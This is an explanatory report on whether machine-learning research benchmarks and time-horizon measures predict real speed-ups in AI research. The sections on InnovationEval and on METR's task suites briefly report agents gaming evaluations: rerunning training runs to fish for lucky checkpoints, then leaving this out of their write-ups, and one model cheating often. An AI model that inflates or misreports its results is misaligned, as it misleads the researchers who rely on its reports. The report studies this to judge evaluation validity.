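# Whether machine-learning research benchmarks predict real speed-ups in AI research

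## What research benchmarks measure and what research acceleration means

Companies that build large AI models now use them to help build the next ones. AI agents (language models that can write and run code, read the results and work through many steps without a person prompting each one) do a growing share of the programming and experimentation in AI research. If they help enough, each new model shortens the time needed to develop the next. Most forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a few years depend partly on whether this is happening and how fast.

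Much of the evidence comes from research benchmarks, which are fixed sets of machine-learning research or engineering tasks on which evaluators score AI agents. Once built, these tests are easy to repeat and fairly cheap to run. A score measures an agent's performance on the test, which is several steps removed from a speed-up in a workplace. Readers often take rising scores as a sign that AI research itself is speeding up, and they may be right, but the scores alone don't establish it.

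### How RE-Bench works

One such test is RE-Bench, the Research Engineering Benchmark, published in November 2024 by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. It has seven environments, each consisting of a computer, a research problem and starting code that works, but not well. In one environment, the solver has to speed up a language model's fine-tuning script without spoiling the result. In another, the solver has to write a faster kernel, a low-level program that carries out one mathematical operation on a graphics processor. In a third, the solver uses small training experiments to predict the best settings for a training run too large to try.

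Every environment has a scoring function that turns a solution into a number, such as a running time or a model's error rate. In most environments, the solver can run this function at any point, see the score and try again. Wijk and colleagues rescaled the results so that the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. They also had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at the same problems. Of these attempts, 82% improved on the starting code and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

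Even on seven fixed problems with one scoring rule, how well AI agents did relative to human experts depended on the time allowed. With two hours in total per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, which for a human meant the best of several separate attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried ideas very quickly but then gained little from extra time, while people started slowly and kept improving.

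Those results are now out of date. By late 2025, as wunan noted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic was reporting that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, with its model scoring near the top of the scale. Stronger models have followed, and in late 2026 test suites of this kind do little to distinguish the best ones.

Three other benchmarks recur in arguments about research speed. *SWE-bench* (2023) gives a model the code of a real Python project and a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model must edit the code to resolve the problem. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and compares agents with the human entrants on the leaderboards. *PaperBench* (2025) requires an agent to reproduce a published AI paper from scratch, and graders check the attempt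 against a detailed rubric that the paper's authors helped validate.

All of these benchmarks normally yield an autonomous score, which measures what the agent achieves with no human help. People have already chosen the problem, written it down and decided what counts as success. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that real research has vaguer goals, longer projects and messier feedback, and requires people to coordinate. They also note that most current tests cover software engineering. Far fewer cover coming up with ideas and deciding which of them deserve an experiment, though a researcher who chooses badly can waste weeks of good coding work.

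### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A score of 40% on one benchmark can't be directly compared with 40% on another, and a benchmark on which most models score near the maximum is no use for comparing them. Two measures are meant to address these problems by putting many tests on one scale.

Time horizon uses human working time as the ruler. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours, the seven RE-Bench problems among them. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran AI agents on all of them, and fitted this curve to each agent's record:

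*p* = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half, so the chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*. This makes *h* the agent's 50% time horizon. RE-Bench problems have no natural pass mark, so an attempt counts as a success if the agent reaches the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

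OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Across models, the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it was five times shorter for an agent with o3's 50% horizon, the curve gives that agent about a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Such an agent would complete some tasks of that length, but not reliably.

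The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent can keep running. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may only mean that the agent performed badly. A horizon in minutes also looks more exact than it is, because human times depend on who does the task. When Kwa, West and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

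The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines 41 benchmarks with a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. It then looks for the values that best explain all the known scores under the formula

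expected score = σ(α · (*C* − *D*))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope reflects how sharply it separates models. Moving from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI set the arbitrary units by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of time horizon.

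Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index and found that capability estimated this way closely tracks the logarithm of time horizon (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They concede that no single number captures what a model can do. Some Claude models, for instance, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. This is a problem for predicting research speed, because a laboratory might gain a good deal from the kind of specialised skill that a general index averages away.

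The ECI can also serve as either the predictor or the outcome. Someone might use a model's ECI score to predict how much the model will help researchers. The rate at which scores rise across a laboratory's successive models measures the laboratory's progress, which is what a forecaster wants to predict.

### Four quantities called "speed-up"

Suppose a researcher spends an hour getting an agent to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken twenty hours by hand. That one task went twenty times faster. But the researcher never built the dashboard before AI made it quick, so it was presumably not worth twenty hours, and the decision to build it now shows only that it seemed worth one. The value of the researcher's work that week may have risen only slightly.

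Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call jobs like this "Cadillac tasks". Timing the tasks people did before AI tends to understate the gain in value, because it ignores their freedom to switch to whatever AI does best. Timing the tasks people choose to do now overstates the gain. This gap between speed and value appears in a survey of 349 technical workers from early 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, while the median answers about the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

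A large time saving can also apply to only a small part of the job. METR (2026) discusses an estimate in which using Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. If such savings have a weight of 0.11 in all work, a standard economic formula gives a gain in output of 0.11 × ln 5, or around 17%.

Time saved and value added both measure uplift, which is how much faster or more productive people become when they are allowed to use AI, compared with working without it or with an older model. The other two quantities describe the laboratory as a whole. Its labour speed-up is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of its researchers. A labour speed-up of 10 adds more than a tenfold increase in staff would, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done in an hour as one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a speed-up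 of 10 to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside the laboratory. The progress speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would have without AI's help.

Code output can grow more than productivity does. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as before AI wrote much of it, a figure Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the true gain by assuming that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and that AI doesn't help with the other half (Kwa, 2026). In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

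To estimate the speed-up for the whole laboratory, Kwa uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that research speed rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, a 2.8-fold increase in labour makes research about 1.8 times faster. The median respondent to Anthropic's staff survey in March said output had risen fourfold. The time needed for coding could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from about 5 to 23, depending on how easily code can substitute for a researcher's other work. One could therefore describe the same laboratory, in the same half-year, as sped up 23, 8, 4, 2.8 or 1.8 times.

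None of these figures is exact. Kwa says that colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling, and that AI may write wordier code or a lot of code that isn't much needed. The finding that each quantity is smaller than the one before is more reliable than the figures themselves. Under the same assumptions, doubling engineers' code output again, to 16 times the old level, would raise the research speed-up only from about 1.8 to 2.1.

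Capabilities can accelerate by less than research does, because models also improve when a company trains them with more computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's capabilities had progressed about twice as fast over the past year as before. Cotra, who also works at METR, works backwards from such a doubling to researchers' productivity. For AI to produce the doubling, Cotra estimates, the company would have to find improvements in algorithmic efficiency (ways to reach the same capability with less training compute) some 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Testing those improvements takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, AI would have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive, which is the square of the speed-up in algorithmic efficiency.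 Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the present figure is nearer 10, about five times the speed-up in capabilities progress.

### Predictive validity

In the testing of people, predictive validity means how well a score forecasts an outcome outside the test. For research benchmarks, that outcome is a speed-up in real research. A benchmark has the weaker form of predictive validity if it ranks models correctly, so that a model with a higher score helps a laboratory more. It has the stronger form if it also predicts the size of the difference, so that someone who sees a score rise from 40% to 60% can tell whether research will go 1.1 times or 3 times as fast.

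A test can rank two models without measuring how much better one is than the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. Lewis argues that every existing measure of AI, including the ECI, has this limitation. The distances between models on the ECI depend on the choice of a logistic curve, and other curves can fit the benchmark data just as well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues similarly argue that raw scores can show research automation getting closer without showing how far off it is.

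Benchmark scores could still help forecast the size of a speed-up if they were calibrated against measured speed-ups for models with different scores, but those measurements are much harder to get than the scores. Scores may not even rank models correctly by the speed-up they provide, because a test of an agent working alone doesn't measure how well people work with it. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, which Kwa cites, open-source developers were about 20% slower with AI than without it, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

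A higher benchmark score leads to faster AI progress only if four conditions hold, and the score measures none of them. The tasks the agent passes must correspond to work that a laboratory can use. That work must save researchers more time than they spend explaining, checking and repairing it. Faster researchers must make the laboratory faster, even though their experiments still queue for the same processors. Finally, the laboratory's faster research must make models improve sooner than they otherwise would have, even as the easy discoveries run out.

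## Passing a benchmark task compared with producing usable research

A benchmark can measure only what its designers can specify in advance, such as a program's running time or, in SWE-bench, whether the edited code passes a set of tests. A laboratory also needs code its engineers can maintain, results its researchers can trust, and ideas worth the computing power needed to test them. In 2026 several groups judged agents' work by these stricter standards, and the agents often did much worse than their benchmark scores suggested, although some kinds of work were exceptions.

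### Code that fits an existing project

Contributors to a large open-source project propose changes to its code by submitting pull requests, or PRs. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges the PR into the main version or asks for changes. SWE-bench uses automatic tests instead of this review. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have checked for faulty tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 edits by five AI models without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but overlook missing tests, which made things easier for the models.

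Reviewers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written edits that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests. Roughly half of the edits that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were merely wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem.

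METR also converted both sets of verdicts into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons shrink, and the ranking of the models also changes. GPT-5 ranks second by the automatic tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. These horizons are rough because METR had to extrapolate beyond the task lengths in the benchmark, so a gap of two minutes means little. But the maintainers' stated reasons support GPT-5's lower rank, since they found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A benchmark of this kind may therefore not even rank models correctly by usefulness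 when their scores are fairly close.

These findings concern first drafts by models from 2024 and 2025. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults. It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Acceptance rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

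Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in the merge study, where maintainers looked at failed edits for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one.

### Vague goals

A SWE-bench task starts from a reported problem, but much research starts from a question for which nobody can say in advance exactly what a good answer would look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two such questions. Each came from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One was whether researchers can split a language model's persona into separate traits and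 control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model calls, further credits for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded each of its two papers as they would a conference submission. One scored 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other scored 1, a strong rejection.

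The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in for only one technical fault. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their own collaborators before the runs, 9 of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Most of the agents' mistakes were errors of judgement. The agents began with hypotheses close to those the human authors had first considered, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. In the second project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline, but it never fundamentally changed course. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been looking for couldn't work.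 One of the human authors called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft it read and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a researcher with the same reviews and several days left might have started again. Kirgis and colleagues caution that they can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because none of the papers it read deserved acceptance.

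Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been biased, because they knew an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. The core team also discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, a second run on the tabular-data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Some faults in the agents' papers, such as exceeding the conference's page limit, also didn't depend on the graders' opinions.

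### Finding a better method and choosing the problem

Those agents may have failed because they had no score to improve. Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents a score but still requires a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agent must invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Epoch AI compares the improvement with that of a recent human method that the agent has never seen. In the first round, this method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

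GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing baseline. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved the improvement by copying techniques it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. That result may understate the model's ability, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limits Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

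The write-ups were misleading as well. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that one run would score higher by luck, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A laboratory that received these reports would have to check each result before building on it, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

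Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better, but still didn't match the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. This is in slight tension with the two shadowed NeurIPS projects, where the engineering went smoothly, but getting an experiment to run is easier than getting a method to deliver its full benefit.

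The 15% compares an agent's best effort with SDPO, a human method that worked well enough to publish. Other researchers presumably used similar amounts of computing power on ideas that failed, and no group of people attempted InnovationEval under the agents' conditions, so the 15% can't show how an agent compares with a typical researcher.

Even here, Epoch AI chose the problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) left more of that choice to the agent, which drew up candidate questions, screened them for known weaknesses and got a critique from a different model. All five reported runs produced a complete paper without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the level of a workshop, which is smaller and usually less selective than a main conference.

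This is weak evidence that agents choose problems well. While Fujimura was still developing the system, the agent's choice of topic often moved a long way when someone reworded the short prompt describing the research area, so whoever wrote that prompt still had much of the influence over the topic. AI reviewers can also be lenient. One reviewing tool in the study by Kirgis and colleagues recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

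### Slow feedback and working with others

Agents have succeeded on some research problems where experiments are quick. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

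Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the team chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. Each training run took less than two hours, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The agents' best method also worked on new datasets, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, it made no improvement distinguishable from noise. They suspect they set up this one trial badly. The agents may also have found methods that exploit quirks of the small models and datasets they used.

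Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later got better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used. That model took only about 30 minutes to train on a single processor, so even the larger models were presumably far from commercial scale. Anthropic adds that the team didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

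Developing a large model gives much slower feedback. A single run of a sample task from the OpenRSI Index, a benchmark still in preview, takes between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI processor. That is eight months of computing on one processor for the smallest task and more than two years for the largest. InnovationEval's budget of 3,000 processor-hours wouldn't cover the smallest. When a run needs this much compute, a researcher can't try a hundred variants and keep the best, and has to use small experiments to choose which one to run in full. One RE-Bench environment tests a version of this skill, but most benchmark tasks let the agent try again with little compute.

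Benchmarks offer less evidence about coordination than about any other part of research. When Wen and colleagues started their nine agents without separate research directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. They made much less progress than agents with separate directions, though they still scored nearly three times as high as the human baseline. Giving each agent its own vague starting point fixed most of the problem, but a person had to come up with that solution. None of these experiments required agents to agree on priorities with colleagues, share scarce processors with another team or learn from a manager that the goal had changed.

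### Are the task suites too unrealistic to use?

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that these gaps are serious enough to discard METR's time-horizon results. Witkin starts from differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real work. METR's tasks can all be scored automatically and involve no other agents. Resources are seldom scarce, one mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and little changes unless the agent changes it. When METR ranked its longer tasks by messiness, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

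The other part of the argument concerns the human completion times used to measure agents' ability. Witkin estimates that METR had about three successful human attempts per task in the set that supplied most of the longer tasks. METR recruited the people mainly through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win. They also lacked the background knowledge of someone doing the task as part of a job. If a task took these people five hours but would take an expert one, an agent that completes it has a one-hour ability that is recorded as five hours.

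The merge study supports Witkin on the scores. Replacing automatic tests with maintainers' judgement cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from about 50 minutes to 8, although the human completion times did not change. The 30% figure comes from models of early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. In mid-2026, METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of around 11.3 hours, according to R&D World. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested, which also supports Witkin, and METR (2026) warns that the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats the cheating.

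Many defenders of the graph care more about the trend than the level. If every estimate of human completion time were five times too high, horizons would still double at the same rate. Witkin replies that the error probably isn't uniform, because relevant expertise may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. Correcting it would then reduce the estimates for long tasks more and make progress look slower. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens. The merge study can't resolve the question because its estimate of the difference in doubling times is so uncertain that METR advises against drawing any conclusion from it.

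Witkin's conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about how AI will affect work is harder to accept. As horizons rose, agents also got better at engineering outside the test suites. Kirgis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent built and shipped an iPhone app, and their own agents completed nearly all the engineering for two research projects. Those agents failed at the things METR's tasks leave out, such as deciding whether the evidence was good enough. Witkin's list of differences helps identify where scores will mislead, but it doesn't show that they mislead everywhere.

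### Small budgets and narrow work

Scores can also be too low. Joel Becker of METR argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that evaluators often stop agents too early or spend too little on them. He would let an agent continue until it stops improving, or at least until it has cost as much as a person would for the same task. Each of the 19 problems in the benchmark WeirdML would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labor, while an agent's run costs a few dollars at most. On PaperBench, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long.

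Becker's team expected agents' scores on RE-Bench to level off as the team allowed more attempts and kept the best one, but the scores kept rising. Scores from a single long attempt do tend to level off, but software can start many short attempts and keep the one with the highest score, because agents in RE-Bench can see their scores as they work.

This method needs a score to select by. On Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended questions, there was no reliable way to tell which of a hundred draft papers was best, and more money didn't obviously help. Both main runs left over half of their budget for model calls unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and still failed. More reasoning within each step did improve the papers. But Becker's argument is much stronger for work that a program can grade, and Becker says that METR doesn't yet know at what point extra spending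 stops helping.

A laboratory has plenty of work that a program can grade, such as speeding up kernels. An engineer can check that a new kernel gives the same output as the old one, within a small tolerance, and then time it. If a kernel accounts for a tenth of a training run's time and an agent makes it twice as fast, the run finishes 5% sooner, and so does every similar run that uses the kernel afterwards. The agent doesn't need to know why the company is training the model. Kirgis and colleagues list other successes of this type, including agents that exceeded a human baseline at finding faster ways to train a small language model.

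For such work, a benchmark score nearly measures what the laboratory wants, provided the agent hasn't cheated and the gain holds at full scale. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents could speed up progress on narrow tasks such as improving efficiency, but doubts that this would lead to explosive progress. Whether it would depends on how much of a laboratory's progress comes from improving metrics it can already measure, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much does.

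Current scores therefore measure skill at implementation, debugging, tuning and optimisation fairly well, at least where experiments are cheap and people have already set the goal. They are a weaker measure of the ability to write maintainable code, and they show little about the ability to choose a question, decide when to abandon an approach, or judge whether a small result justifies a very expensive run. If a laboratory can leave those decisions to its researchers and give the measurable work to agents, it could benefit substantially from agents that would fail as independent researchers.

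## How reliable an agent must be before delegation saves time

Even when an agent succeeds at a task, the researcher has to spend time explaining the task and checking the result. If the result is wrong, somebody still has to do the work. A benchmark normally measures only the agent's success rate, so it leaves out most of what determines whether delegation saves time.

### The break-even success rate

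Suppose a task would take a researcher *h* hours. (In METR's curve, *h* stood for the time horizon. Here it is the length of the task.) Briefing the agent takes *b* hours, checking its work takes *v* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the researcher notices, discards the work and does the task by hand. The researcher always spends *b* + *v* hours and spends a further *h* hours with probability 1 − *p*, so delegation takes on average

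*b* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h* hours.

Delegation saves time if this is less than *h*, which simplifies to

*p* > (*b* + *v*) / *h*.

If briefing and checking together take a quarter as long as the task, the agent has to succeed more than a quarter of the time.

Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and delegating it takes 15 minutes of briefing and 45 minutes of checking. These numbers and those in the worked examples below are illustrations, not measurements.

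| Agent's success rate | Average time if delegated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 0.9 (a loss) |
| 25% | 4.0 hours | 1.0 (break-even) |
| 46% | 3.2 hours | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1.8 hours | 2.2 |
| 95% | 1.2 hours | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1.0 hour | 4.0 |

The same rise in success rate increases the speed-up more when the agent is already fairly reliable. Going from 46% to 66% raises the speed-up from 1.3 to 1.7, while going from 75% to 95% raises it from 2 to 3.3. A 20-point gain on a benchmark therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in speed-up, even if the benchmark's tasks match the researcher's work exactly.

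The speed-up also has a ceiling of *h*/(*b* + *v*), here 4, because even a perfect agent needs briefing and its work needs checking. Near the ceiling, reducing the time for briefing and checking helps more than improving the agent. If the agent already succeeds 95% of the time, making it perfect raises the speed-up from 3.3 to 4, while halving the time for briefing and checking instead raises it to 5.7.

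The formula assumes that the researcher can do something else while the agent runs, and that a failed attempt is worthless. The second assumption is often too pessimistic. If finishing a failed draft takes two hours instead of four, delegation at a 46% success rate takes about 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.9. If finishing the draft takes less than three hours, delegation saves time even with an agent that never succeeds alone. In practice, people often rescue or redirect an agent partway through. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that over half of the company's agents' successes on tasks that take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

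### Failures that checking misses

A different assumption makes the formula too optimistic: that the researcher catches every failure. Suppose that checking misses a share *m* of failures, and that each missed failure costs *L* hours later, when someone has to trace the fault and repair whatever they built on it. The average time becomes

*b* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*h* + *mL*].

If one failure in five slips through and costs 20 hours, the average failure in the four-hour example costs 7.2 hours instead of 4. The break-even success rate rises from 25% to 58%. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time, which seemed to make the researcher 1.3 times as fast, now makes the job take 4.9 hours instead of 4. At 95%, the speed-up falls only from 3.3 to 2.9. (People make mistakes too, so *L* should count only the damage beyond what the researcher's own errors would have caused.)

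OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 shows how one missed error can spread. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day. Mathematicians could find these errors by reading, but a mistake in the code that prepares training data may show up only as a slightly worse model, and nobody may ever trace it.

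More careful checking reduces these losses, but it becomes harder to justify as agents improve. Cutting the share of missed failures from 20% to 5% would save an average of 1.3 hours per task with the agent that succeeds 46% of the time, but only 7 minutes with the agent that succeeds 95% of the time. A researcher with a very reliable agent therefore has good reason to check quickly, and will then miss some of the few errors that remain.

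### Why the threshold varies so much between tasks

A program can do most of the checking when the task is to write a faster kernel. If checking takes three minutes and briefing still takes 15, the break-even success rate for a four-hour task is 7.5%. Checking whether an analysis supports its conclusion may mean repeating much of the analysis. If that takes two and a half hours, the break-even rate for a task of the same length is 69%. An agent that succeeds half the time would therefore save a lot of time on the kernel but lose time on the analysis.

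Laboratories can also reduce the effort of checking by changing how they work. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Brian Yang of OpenAI described how his team built ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, isolated environments for the agents and batched reviews of their pull requests. Yang still listed low-quality code and unsafe actions by agents among the possible failures.

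Quick checking also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Delegating the four-hour task to an agent that succeeds 20% of the time takes longer, on average, than doing it by hand. But if four copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If a program can pick out the right answer and the researcher inspects only that one, the average time falls to 2.6 hours. If the researcher has to check the attempts in turn until one is good, the average is 4.1 hours, slightly worse than doing the task by hand.

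Real attempts aren't independent, however. An agent tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that in METR's records of repeated attempts, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Retrying therefore helps less than the simple calculation suggests.

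An agent must be more reliable when each step of a project depends on the one before. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a ten-step project correctly only 60% of the time, and a 20-step project 36% of the time. Noticing and repairing some of its own mistakes, as it may do, would improve these odds. Otherwise, a researcher can check the work after every step, so that a failure means redoing one step instead of the whole project, but must then spend time on ten checks for a ten-step project.

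Expensive training runs raise the required success rate further. Suppose a failure in the four-hour task also wastes computing power worth as much to the laboratory as 96 hours of a researcher's time, and that a person would have avoided the mistake. Each failure then sets the laboratory back by the equivalent of 100 hours, and delegation is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than 97% of the time. The agent can still write the code for such a run, but someone will want to test it at small scale first, which adds to the work of checking.

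### From a 50% horizon to 99% reliability

METR's best-known figure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. A 50% success rate is more than enough for the kernel but far too low for the training run, so a laboratory also needs to know how long a task can be before an agent's reliability drops below 80%, 95% or 99%.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work this out. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, as a radioactive material loses half its atoms in each half-life. That length is the 50% horizon, *H*, and the longest task an agent completes with probability *p* takes a person

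*t* = *H* × log₂(1/*p*).

By this calculation, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 16 hours, or two working days, would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 5 hours. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

Other curves give even shorter times. For its logistic curve, METR (2026) gives the formula *t* = *H* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where β again sets how steeply success falls with task length. Hamilton (2026) instead fitted a Weibull curve, which has a shape parameter κ that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people.

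The table applies the three curves to the same 16-hour horizon. The METR column assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical of METR's results, and the Weibull column assumes a κ of 0.6.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 32 minutes | 13 minutes |
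| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |

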